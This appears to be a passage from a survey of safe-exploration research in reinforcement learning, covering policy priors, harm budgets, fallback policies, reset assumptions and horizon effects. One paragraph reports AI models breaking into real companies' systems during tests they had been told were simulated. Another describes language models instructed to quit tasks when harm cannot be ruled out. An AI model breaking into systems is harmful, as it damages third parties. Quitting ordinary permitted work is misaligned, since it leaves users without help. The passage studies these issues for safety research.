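Safe states are hard to list when states are continuous, but a designer may have a cautious policy from a simulator or past data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from such a policy. At each step, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if the agent takes one more exploratory action and then follows the cautious policy. It adds this estimate to the harm done so far, and if the total reaches a set budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy immediately.

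SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned simulation, which ends whenever the agent would switch to the cautious policy. The agent is then credited only with the reward the cautious policy would get, so it learns to look for safe policies that do better. SOOPER's regret grows sublinearly with the number of episodes under the paper's assumptions, which include known limits on how quickly the environment's behaviour can change. On a real race car that had to avoid three tyres, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training.

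Here the horizon affects safety as well as reward, because the budget applies to discounted harm. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step can do up to 1 unit of harm. A policy that does no harm for 920 steps and then 1 unit on every later step has a total discounted harm of less than 0.01, so a budget of 0.01 would permit it. A higher γ gives late harm more weight, but it also makes the agent more cautious under uncertainty, because the penalty for uncertainty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999.

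In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent needs to know T to set the algorithm's step size to 1/√T. The proof that the agent's planned policies are safe relies on confidence limits instead of this step size.

A cautious policy also ensures the agent always has a safe option. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as long as its confidence limits hold, the known safe policies remain in the safe set in every episode. Learning can then stop only because no safe policy offers enough new information.

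Many methods with a fallback assume that it has slack, meaning it stays below the harm limit by a known amount. Suppose the limit is an average harm of 0.10 per step, the fallback averages 0.06, and no action causes more than 1. The agent can then try unknown actions on 4 per cent of steps without exceeding the limit. Slack doesn't help if a single unknown action could be fatal.

For language models that act through software tools, the fallback can be as simple as quitting. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a test of 12 models on 144 tasks. Researchers told the models to quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and Plaut notes that the instruction may have worked simply by reminding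 the models to be careful.

### Depending on resets

SOOPER learns in episodes, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning in a single run without resets as an open problem. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) treats the ability to reset as something to prove, and its algorithm chooses only trials that meet a safety requirement and allow a reset with probability at least 1 − ξ. Even so, a small risk of a failed reset in each trial can add up to a large one over many trials.

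This assumption can fail. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests whose instructions described a simulation. This happened because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Restarting the test would not undo a break-in. The incidents are an illustration, not evidence for any of the theorems.

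### When a longer run justifies more risk

In the example with hints, the agent needs more evidence before it acts when the horizon is longer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a problem where a longer horizon instead allows the agent to take larger risks. At each step, the agent sees a new situation and either follows a policy it has already learned or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but can do unlimited damage in unfamiliar situations. The expected reward can fall by at most L per unit of distance from a familiar situation where the policy works well.

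The agent abstains in any situation more than ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of steps in the run. Within that distance, it divides the possible situations into small regions and follows the policy in each until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful there. The limit is 6.9 for a run of 1,000 steps and 13.8 for a million. A single trial at the limit can therefore lose about twice as much in the million-step run, but that loss is a much smaller share of the reward the agent could collect.

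The horizon has opposite effects in the two problems. A fatal press makes the agent lose all its later reward, so the damage grows with the length of the run. In Liaw and Plaut's problem, the loss from a bad trial is fixed, while what the agent learns can be useful for the rest of the run. A designer therefore can't simply assume a very long horizon to be cautious, because that makes the agent wait longer in the first problem but lets it try more dangerous things in the second.

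If situations come from a fixed distribution, their algorithm has sublinear regret. If every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, a single trial may cause a loss of about LT, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The agent then can't safely learn whether the policy works in those situations.

Liaw and Plaut write that the doubling trick can remove the need to know the horizon T. This is plausible because any given loss becomes negligible if the run is long enough, so the errors are irreparable only for a fixed T. They suggest studying inescapable traps as a different model of catastrophe, in which some errors would be irreparable at every T.
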